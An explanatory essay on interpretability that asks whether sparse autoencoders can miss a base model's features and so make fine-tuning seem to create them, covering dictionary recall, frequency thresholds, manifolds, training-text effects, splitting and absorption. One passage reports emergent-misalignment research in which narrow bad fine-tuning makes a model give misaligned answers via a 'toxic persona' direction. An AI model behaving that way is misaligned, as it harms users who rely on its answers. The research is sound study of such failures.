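# Can a sparse dictionary miss a base model's feature and make fine-tuning seem to have created it?

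## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning created a feature?

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, until it answers questions, refuses certain requests or reasons at length before it replies. Model diffing is the study of what this further training changes inside the model. Researchers often find a concept in the fine-tuned model that they cannot find in the base model, and they usually take this to mean that fine-tuning created it. Whether they are right depends on what "created" means and on the tool they used to look for the concept, in most cases a sparse autoencoder.

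### Activations and features

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that holds what the model has computed about the token so far. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

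A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis and its counterexamples. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of fixed directions, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. Directions are easier to interpret than neurons, but the assumption that a feature is a single direction sometimes fails. For example, researchers have found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles.

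A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. Models seem to hold many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps seldom cause trouble because most features are absent from most tokens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example in which three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A simple rule recovers a feature's strength exactly if it is the only one present. But if all three are present equally, they cancel to zero, and the activation is identical to one with no features present.

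### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to recover such directions without naming the concepts in advance. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers, one for each entry in a learned dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which entry i reads the activation, b and cᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the activation from those numbers:

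x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dictionary entry is a latent. The vector dᵢ is its decoder direction, usually of length one, and the latent fires on a token when fᵢ is above zero. Training adjusts all of these quantities to lower the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a great many activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues). The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. The sum on the right is a penalty on firing. It keeps most latents at zero on any one token, and λ sets how heavy it is. The decoder directions need a fixed length because the network could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents.

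A dictionary's width is how many latents it has, and its sparsity is how few of them fire on a typical token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses 4,096 latents, of which about 64 fire per token. Width can overstate how many latents a dictionary actually uses, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Those that do fire are called "alive".

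The three directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), make a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. The encoder uses the same three directions, the offsets are zero, and λ = 0.1.

Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (2, 0). The error is zero, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2.

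Adding feature 2 at strength 1 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only latent 1 fires, at 1.5, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) and the squared error is 0.75. The dictionary has a latent that points exactly along feature 2, but it does not fire even though feature 2 is in the activation.

Finally, if we delete latent 3 from the dictionary and present feature 3 alone at strength 2, both remaining latents compute −1, so neither fires and the whole activation becomes reconstruction error. The model has not changed, but a researcher who reads only the list of latents will conclude that it has two features.

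A latent is part of the dictionary, while a feature is part of the model, and either can exist without a match in the other. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Even a latent with a persuasive label may match nothing that the model uses. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people tried to name a pattern shared by the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and for 82% of random directions.

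### Ways to compare two models

Researchers have four main ways to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. They can train a separate dictionary on each model and match the latents afterwards, usually by the angle between decoder directions. They can train one dictionary on the base model and apply it unchanged to both. They can fine-tune the base model's dictionary, introducing the new data and the new model in separate stages, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Or they can train a single dictionary on both models at once, giving each latent one decoder direction per model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this last kind of dictionary, called a crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

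Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries can show differences even when the underlying model is the same. In a control that Shi and colleagues describe, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. For 94% of the latents in one dictionary, the other had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The remaining 6%, about 180 latents, would have looked like differences between models if one dictionary had come from a base model and the other from a chat model.

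A fixed base dictionary avoids that problem, but it contains only directions found in the base model. It can show an old latent becoming more or less active, though it has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning added. An added direction contributes to the reconstruction error or causes unusual activations among the old latents.

### Four meanings of "new"

In the strictest sense, "fine-tuning created a feature" means that the fine-tuned model has a direction for some property and the base model had none. But fine-tuning can also rotate an existing direction. If the base model represented the same property along another direction, fine-tuning changed the vector but did not create the feature. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a feature that training introduced from one that the two models represent differently.

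In a weaker sense, fine-tuning creates a feature when it makes an existing direction more active. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, to GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning. The "before" model had already been through chat training, so it is not strictly a base model. The researchers ranked latents by how much their average activation rose, then steered with each of the top 1,000 by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations.

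Ten latents stood out. The strongest, named "toxic persona", fires in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed them. The latent's activity was already rising when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the measured misalignment was still zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the same kind of amplification in four open-weight models, for features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The steering results are good evidence that directions present before fine-tuning drive the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing else, since a dictionary fixed in advance would be unlikely to find a new feature.

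"New" can also mean that an old direction fires on different inputs, even though the total amount of firing may hardly change. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that the base model already has the mechanisms for reasoning and that training teaches it when to use them. It sorts the reasoning steps of "thinking" models into categories, builds a vector for each category in the base model, and shows that these vectors steer the base model's reasoning. But steering only shows what happens when someone pushes an activation along a direction, not how often the base model's activations move that way without steering. In practice, this meaning is also hard to distinguish from the previous one, because a latent's average activation over test prompts rises whether it fires more strongly on the same inputs or starts firing on new ones.

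The last meaning is that fine-tuning combines old directions in a new way, or connects them to new behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it over the same reasoning traces. For each model, they computed a vector by averaging the activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracting the overall average. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

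So the direction existed before fine-tuning and has a new effect after it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that the reasoning model adds together, partly because it is active throughout the text and does not line up neatly with where backtracking happens. They tested one pair of models, and random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s, though fewer.

Many researchers suspect that fine-tuning mostly works in these weaker ways. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, states as fact that fine-tuning mainly re-weights or combines features from pretraining. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a common hypothesis that still lacks conclusive evidence.

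### From a missing latent to a missing feature

If a researcher finds a latent in the fine-tuned model's dictionary but no counterpart in the base model's, that finding is consistent with all four meanings.

If the direction is new, the base dictionary has no latent for it. An old feature can also lack a latent if it is rare enough. If a feature of strength 2 appears on one token in ten million in the base model, leaving it out adds 4 to the squared error on those tokens but only 0.0000004 on average, and almost any other use of a latent lowers the loss more. If fine-tuning raises the rate to one token in a thousand, the average error from leaving it out is ten thousand times larger, and the new dictionary will probably include it. An old feature with new triggers can also be missed, either because the base dictionary was trained on web pages that seldom activate it or because its latent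 has a label (villains in fiction, say) that nobody connects with bad medical advice.

When old directions start occurring together, training can produce a new latent for the combination. Suppose three perpendicular directions that rarely occurred together now always do, each at strength 1. Representing them with three separate latents incurs a penalty of 3λ. One latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the same activation at strength √3, for a penalty of about 1.73λ, so training favours the single latent. Its cosine similarity with each of the old directions is 0.58, so under a matching threshold of 0.7 it has no counterpart in the base model, even though the base model already had all three directions.

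The inference therefore has two steps: the base dictionary has no latent for the concept, so the base model has no feature for it; the fine-tuned model does have one, so fine-tuning created it. Earlier work on crosscoders had treated latents with no base-model direction as concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Minder and colleagues examined this reasoning and found that many of those concepts exist in both models. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a feature's apparent absence from the original model does not show that the model lacks the representation. A false absence is the mistaken conclusion that a model lacks a feature because the dictionary has no latent for it.

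The severity of the mistake depends on the dictionary's recall, the share of the model's real features for which it has a latent. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the base model has a certain feature. If recall is 90%, finding no latent for the feature lowers that probability to about 9%, but if recall is 10%, the probability only falls to 47%, and the researcher has learned almost nothing. Nobody can measure recall directly without a full list of a large model's features, which nobody has, but the available evidence suggests it is low. According to Shi and colleagues, the team that trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet expected to be orders of magnitude short of the full set of features.

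A model can have a feature even when the dictionary shows no matching latent. The dictionary may have too few latents, all of them taken up by more common or stronger features. It may also cover the concept but divide it differently, for instance as several narrow latents in one model and a single broad one in the other, so that a one-to-one match fails.

The third is the reconstruction error. Features that a narrow dictionary omits end up there, but a wide dictionary can leave features there too. With the penalty above, the best activation for a latent that alone represents a feature of strength s is s − λ/2, and no latent fires for a feature weaker than λ/2, however many latents are free. In the worked example, that cut-off is 0.05. If a feature is just below the cut-off in the base model and just above it after fine-tuning, fine-tuning will seem to have created it.

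## How large must a dictionary be before a rare concept gets its own entry?

A dictionary can miss a feature because it has too few latents. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N alive latents probably has one for any concept that occurs more than about once in every N tokens of the text used to train the dictionary. This rule comes from one study of one model. A concept can be rare in the dictionary's training text but common in the model's conversations with users. Some features may also take up thousands of latents each, in which case widening a dictionary reveals fewer new features than its size suggests.

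### Counting concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. A latent counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
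| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Most latents in the largest dictionary went unused, so 32 times the width gave only about 11 times as many alive latents. But the two wider dictionaries covered subjects that the smallest one lacked. For example, both had a group of earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, where the smallest dictionary had nothing related.

To find out which concepts had a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman barely did.

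Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. If every borough has its own feature, the dictionary's recall for boroughs is about 60%. At that recall, if we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a feature, finding no latent for it lowers that chance only to about 29%.

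However, Templeton and colleagues caution that a dictionary can lack a latent for a concept and still capture the information, because a model can specify a concept by combining broader features. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. A dictionary with latents for both could reconstruct the activation well without a latent for the city. The model may likewise have no separate feature for some of the missing boroughs, in which case the dictionary has not missed a feature.

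The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have a latent. The researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), all with unambiguous one-word names. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The probability of having a latent followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

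For the largest dictionary, this puts the threshold at slightly less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Olah and Jermyn have suggested that models may hold a very large number of such rare features. A larger dictionary would also need more training text. If learning a latent takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

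Many dictionaries that researchers use to study fine-tuning are much smaller. If the rule carries over to other models, the 2.1 million latents that OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment would cover most concepts that occur more than once in about 2 million tokens. A dictionary of 4,096 latents would cover only those that occur more than once in about 4,000 tokens.

The rule is based on only one layer of one model, and only on concepts that have a name to search for, which excludes flattery and hesitation, for example. The number of alive latents is also uncertain, because a latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, and would then be counted as dead.

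Matching concepts to latents can also mislead, because a wider dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that matching scores rise steadily with width even for an untrained dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it considers five latents per concept at every width. Lucky matches would also not explain why common concepts have latents and rare ones do not. The 2026 study reports a similar effect of rarity in image models, where a dictionary had no latent for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in very few of its training images.

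### Why common features come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of a dictionary as a problem of dividing N latents among the model's features. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie at right angles to one another. The total loss is then a sum over features:

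L = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is present, and nᵢ is the number of latents it receives. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on those tokens, including the reconstruction error and the penalty on firing.

In the simplest case, every feature is discrete: it is either absent or present at strength 1. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, but only the penalty λ if it has one, because the latent reconstructs it perfectly. A second latent would not lower the loss further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). Since 1 − λ is the same for every feature, the loss is lowest when the N latents go to the N most frequent features.

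Real features also differ in strength. If we account for how the penalty weakens a latent's firing, a latent for a feature of strength s lowers the loss by p(s − λ/2)² when s > λ/2. A feature ten times as strong as another can therefore be about a hundred times as rare and its latent will still lower the loss by as much. So if fine-tuning strengthens an old feature enough, the feature will gain a latent even if it is present on the same tokens as before.

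The discrete model may also explain why the threshold is close to one over the number of latents. Under Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, the thousandth most common word is about a thousandth as frequent as the most common one. If features follow the same law, the last of N features to receive a latent is 1/N as frequent as the most common feature. Templeton and colleagues offer this connection as speculation.

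Some researchers already rely on this rule. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses artificial data with 16,384 known features and assumes that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent. In practice the cut-off is less sharp. *Position* (2025) tested whether repeated training finds the same features, also on artificial data. In its dictionaries of 10,000 latents, common features reappeared across training runs much more reliably than rare ones. A feature near the threshold may therefore have a latent in one dictionary and none in another trained on the same model.

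### Features that take up many latents

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface in activation space, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Suppose a dictionary has four latents for a circle, pointing north, south, east and west. Together they can reconstruct every point on it exactly, but reconstructing a north-east point takes two of them, each firing at 0.71, for a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ. A fifth latent pointing north-east could reconstruct that point alone, for a penalty of λ.

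If λ = 0.1, the fifth latent reduces the loss by about 0.04 each time the north-east point occurs, whereas a latent for a missing discrete feature reduces it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The fifth latent is therefore the better choice if the north-east point is more than about 22 times as common as the missing feature. This is easily satisfied, because under Zipf's law the most common feature is a million times as common as the millionth.

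Michaud and colleagues observed this effect, which they call tiling, when they trained small dictionaries on a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

They adapted an earlier model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity to work out how tiling affects a whole dictionary. The model assumes that the frequency of the i-th most common feature follows pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is L(n) = n^−β. When α is large, frequency drops steeply from common features to rare ones. A small β means that the loss falls slowly as latents are added, so extra latents remain useful even for a feature that already has many.

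At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no improvement. The benefit of one more latent, βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), must therefore be the same for every feature, which gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of features that receive at least one latent. The rarest of them receives about one, so nᵢ ≈ (D/i)^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

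N ≈ D^γ × (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

If β is greater than α, then γ is less than 1 and the sum in brackets grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so doubling the latents doubles the number of features found. But if β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant. In that case N grows as D^γ, and therefore

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents then finds only about 29 times as many features, and finding 100 times as many features takes about 530 times as many latents. The most common feature takes up roughly 30% of the dictionary.

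A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet does not rule this out. In the model, the frequency of the rarest feature found is proportional to D^−(1+α), which scales as N^−(1+α) if α is the smaller exponent and as N^−(1+β) if β is. A threshold of about 1/N therefore suggests that the smaller exponent is close to zero, but not whether it is α or β. If it is α, the number of features found grows almost in proportion to width. If it is β, most of the latents may be tiling manifolds. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the threshold would fall as N^−1.1. Over the 11-fold range that Templeton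 and colleagues covered, that differs from 1/N by a factor of only about 1.3, which would be hard to see in curves that overlap approximately.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, because the true frequencies of features and the shapes of their manifolds are unknown. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries (public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models) by how often they fire. The slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But frequency in their model falls with an exponent of 1 + α, so these slopes would make α about −0.43 to −0.26, and with a negative α, tiling would not slow the discovery of features. How often latents fire is also an uncertain guide to how often features occur, because tiling divides one feature's occurrences among many latents.

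They also consider a more speculative estimate of α, based on how quickly language models improve as they grow, which gives 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study. They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With that β, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents would represent 92 times as many features if α is 0.07, or 37 times as many if α is 0.34.

Hollow spheres may be unrealistic, however, because all their points are equally far from the centre, while a real feature can vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds are not a problem in practice.

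They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope directly. Latents packed onto the same manifold should have nearly parallel decoder directions, and few did. But this test could miss some tiling. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied dictionaries for the language model Llama 3.1-8B and found that the similarity of decoder directions did not reveal which latents belonged to the same manifold. Whether latents fired together or avoided firing together was a better guide.

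The same study found clear signs of tiling in a real language model. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. But the danger that Michaud and colleagues describe depends on whether manifolds keep taking up more latents as dictionaries grow.

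The benefit of extra width also varies between layers. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Extra width reduced reconstruction error less in the middle layers than about five-sixths of the way through the model. It also helped less where the activations lay on more curved, higher-dimensional surfaces. This is a reason not to assume that a threshold measured in Sonnet's middle layer holds elsewhere, although reconstruction error does not measure how many concepts a dictionary contains.

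### The text that trains the dictionary

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's mattered, because the two sets of text were very similar. The loss function suggests that, once the model has a feature, the value of giving it a latent depends on how often it occurs in the dictionary's training text. Dictionary training minimises the average loss over that text, so pᵢ is the fraction of its tokens on which the feature is present. The model's training data affects whether the model has the feature at all and how strongly it represents it.

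Suppose that a chat model has a feature for users who try to talk it out of a refusal. The feature is present on one in 100 million tokens of web text and one in a million tokens of chat text. A dictionary with 12 million alive latents has a threshold of about one token in 12 million. If researchers train the dictionary on web text, the feature is about eight times too rare and will probably have no latent. If they use the same model but train the dictionary on chat text, the feature is about 12 times as common as it needs to be and will probably have one.

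To find this feature with web text alone, the researchers would need about 100 million alive latents, or nearly 300 million in total if 65% are dead. Replacing 7 or 8% of the web text with chat text would be much easier and would bring the feature up to the threshold. Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned Sonnet, but they trained their dictionaries without any text in the conversational format that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude. Their dictionaries may therefore be especially likely to miss features that matter mainly in conversation.

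Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how the choice of training text affects dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One learned from the Pile, a public collection that they describe as web text, and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They wrapped the web text in the markers that Qwen uses for a user's message to keep the format constant.

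They then checked how well each dictionary captured the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified in earlier work. To compute it, they subtracted the model's average activation at the end of 64 harmless requests from its average at the end of 64 harmful ones. This gave them a direction they knew was important and had found without using a dictionary.

The chat-text dictionary captured the refusal direction far better than the web-text dictionary, which needed more than 32 latents to approximate it better than a single chat-text latent did. The most important chat-text latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text dictionary, the latent closest to the refusal direction often fired on or around harmful words, such as "bomb". The researchers suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are much rarer,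 so a dictionary of this size has no separate latent for harmful instructions.

The usual measures of quality barely showed this. On chat text, the chat-text dictionary explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the web-text dictionary still explained 75%.

Other researchers have deliberately changed the training text to find rare features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that broad training text forces a limited number of latents to capture the most common patterns, and reports that dictionaries trained on medical text learned more specific medical features than Gemma Scope's did. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts in a chosen domain. Kissane and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which extra synthetic text about bioweapons led a dictionary to learn more features on that subject.

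Kissane and colleagues also trained two dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, one on chat text and one on web text, and these gave the result most relevant to model diffing. The base model's chat-text dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's own web-text dictionary did, and it had a latent closer to that direction. For capturing this direction, the text used to train the dictionary mattered more than which model it was trained on.

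A dictionary trained on the base model can learn a latent close to the refusal direction when its training text contains enough requests. This suggests that the base model already represented something similar, though not that it used the direction to refuse. If researchers instead train the base model's dictionary on web text and the chat model's on conversations, they may find a refusal latent only in the chat model's dictionary and conclude that fine-tuning created it.

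The experiment covers one small model and one older type of SAE. Each combination of model and text has only one dictionary, so chance in training could explain some of the differences. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether a much wider web-text dictionary would have found the refusal direction, as the frequency rule predicts.

Training both dictionaries on the same text removes this source of error, as long as the text includes the situations in which the fine-tuned model behaves differently. Using the same text does not help when fine-tuning makes a feature the base model already had frequent enough on that text to get its own entry.

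## How can feature splitting make an old feature look new?

Two dictionaries can both represent a concept but divide it differently. For example, one may have a single latent for San Francisco where the other has eleven narrower ones. If the first dictionary is for the base model and the second is for the fine-tuned model, a researcher who matches latents one by one will find several without a counterpart and may conclude that fine-tuning created them. Two dictionaries of the same model can differ this way too, so a count of unmatched latents means little unless we know how many to expect when the model has not changed.

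### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues gave the example of base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every part of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three: one fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and another on strings that encode readable text. The dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more.

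Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. The San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The narrower latents can reflect real differences in how the model behaves. One latent in the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" more likely to follow. A narrower latent in a larger dictionary fires on "the" in machine-learning text and makes words such as "dataset" more likely. The model made this distinction regardless of the dictionary's size, but only the larger dictionary had a latent for it.

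Splitting can also hide the broad feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, which may be the feature the model actually uses. If the base model's dictionary is split this way and the fine-tuned model's dictionary has a general punctuation latent, that latent may look new.

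Two dictionaries of the same width can also divide a subject differently. Common and strong features get more latents, so if fine-tuning strengthens a group of related features, the new dictionary may divide them more finely than the old one did.

Whether the narrow latents then match the old broad one depends on how many there are. Suppose that the broad latent covers n equally common sub-topics. The activation for each sub-topic is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a direction of its own of length r, and all these directions are perpendicular. The best single latent for the whole subject points along the average of the n activations. Its cosine similarity with the narrow latent for any one sub-topic is

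√((1 + r²/n) / (1 + r²))

If r = 1.5, the similarity is 0.81 for two sub-topics but only 0.61 for eleven. With a cut-off of 0.7, both latents from a two-way split match the old latent, but none from an eleven-way split do. If the method allows each latent only one partner, ten of the eleven will be unmatched however similar they are to the old latent.

### Composition

Bricken and colleagues noticed that as dictionaries grow, some latents merge as well as split. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct any coloured shape using two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to fire.

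The penalty on firing favours latents for the combinations, just as it favours a single latent for old directions that start occurring together. Dictionaries that keep only the *k* strongest latents have a similar bias, because one latent for a combination takes up one of the *k* places, while two separate latents take up two.

A base model can have a feature for "blue" even though its dictionary has latents only for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. A separate "blue" latent in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may then look new. Similarly, if the base dictionary has "blue" and "square" latents, a "blue square" latent in the fine-tuned model's dictionary may be mistaken for a new feature.

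### Absorption

In absorption, the broad latent remains in the dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this in latents for the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires on that word and also encodes that it starts with S.

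The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise words starting with S. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find a direction in the activations. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on its own words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

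They then prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. After they removed the probe's direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the "starts with S" part of the latent.

Absorption happens because "short" never appears without "starts with S". One latent that points along the sum of the two directions again incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents, and the broad latent can then stay inactive on "short" without loss of accuracy.

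Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features appeared independently, each latent recovered one of them. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent pointed along the sum of the two features.

Absorption can make an old feature seem to have spread to new inputs. Suppose the base model's dictionary has a broad latent for apologies and a narrow one for apologies in customer-service emails. The narrow latent has absorbed the broad one on those emails, so the broad one doesn't fire there. If the fine-tuned model's dictionary has only the broad latent, it will fire on the emails. Fine-tuning will then appear to have extended the feature to emails, even if both models represent apologies there equally strongly.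 Comparing decoder directions may not reveal the mistake, because a similarity as low as 0.12 would normally count as no match.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but its broad latents may also have more gaps. However, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that some broad latents lost at intermediate widths return in even larger dictionaries.

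The Matryoshka SAE partly remedies this by training a series of nested dictionaries at once. The smallest must reconstruct the activations by itself, so its latents have to stay broad. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this substantially reduces splitting, composition and absorption but does not eliminate redundant or composite latents.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find which latents in a larger dictionary carry information that a smaller one lacks. They applied it to eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B.

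The first step was to add a single latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, if a dictionary already reconstructs the activation (2, 0) perfectly, adding a duplicate latent changes the reconstruction to (4, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 4.

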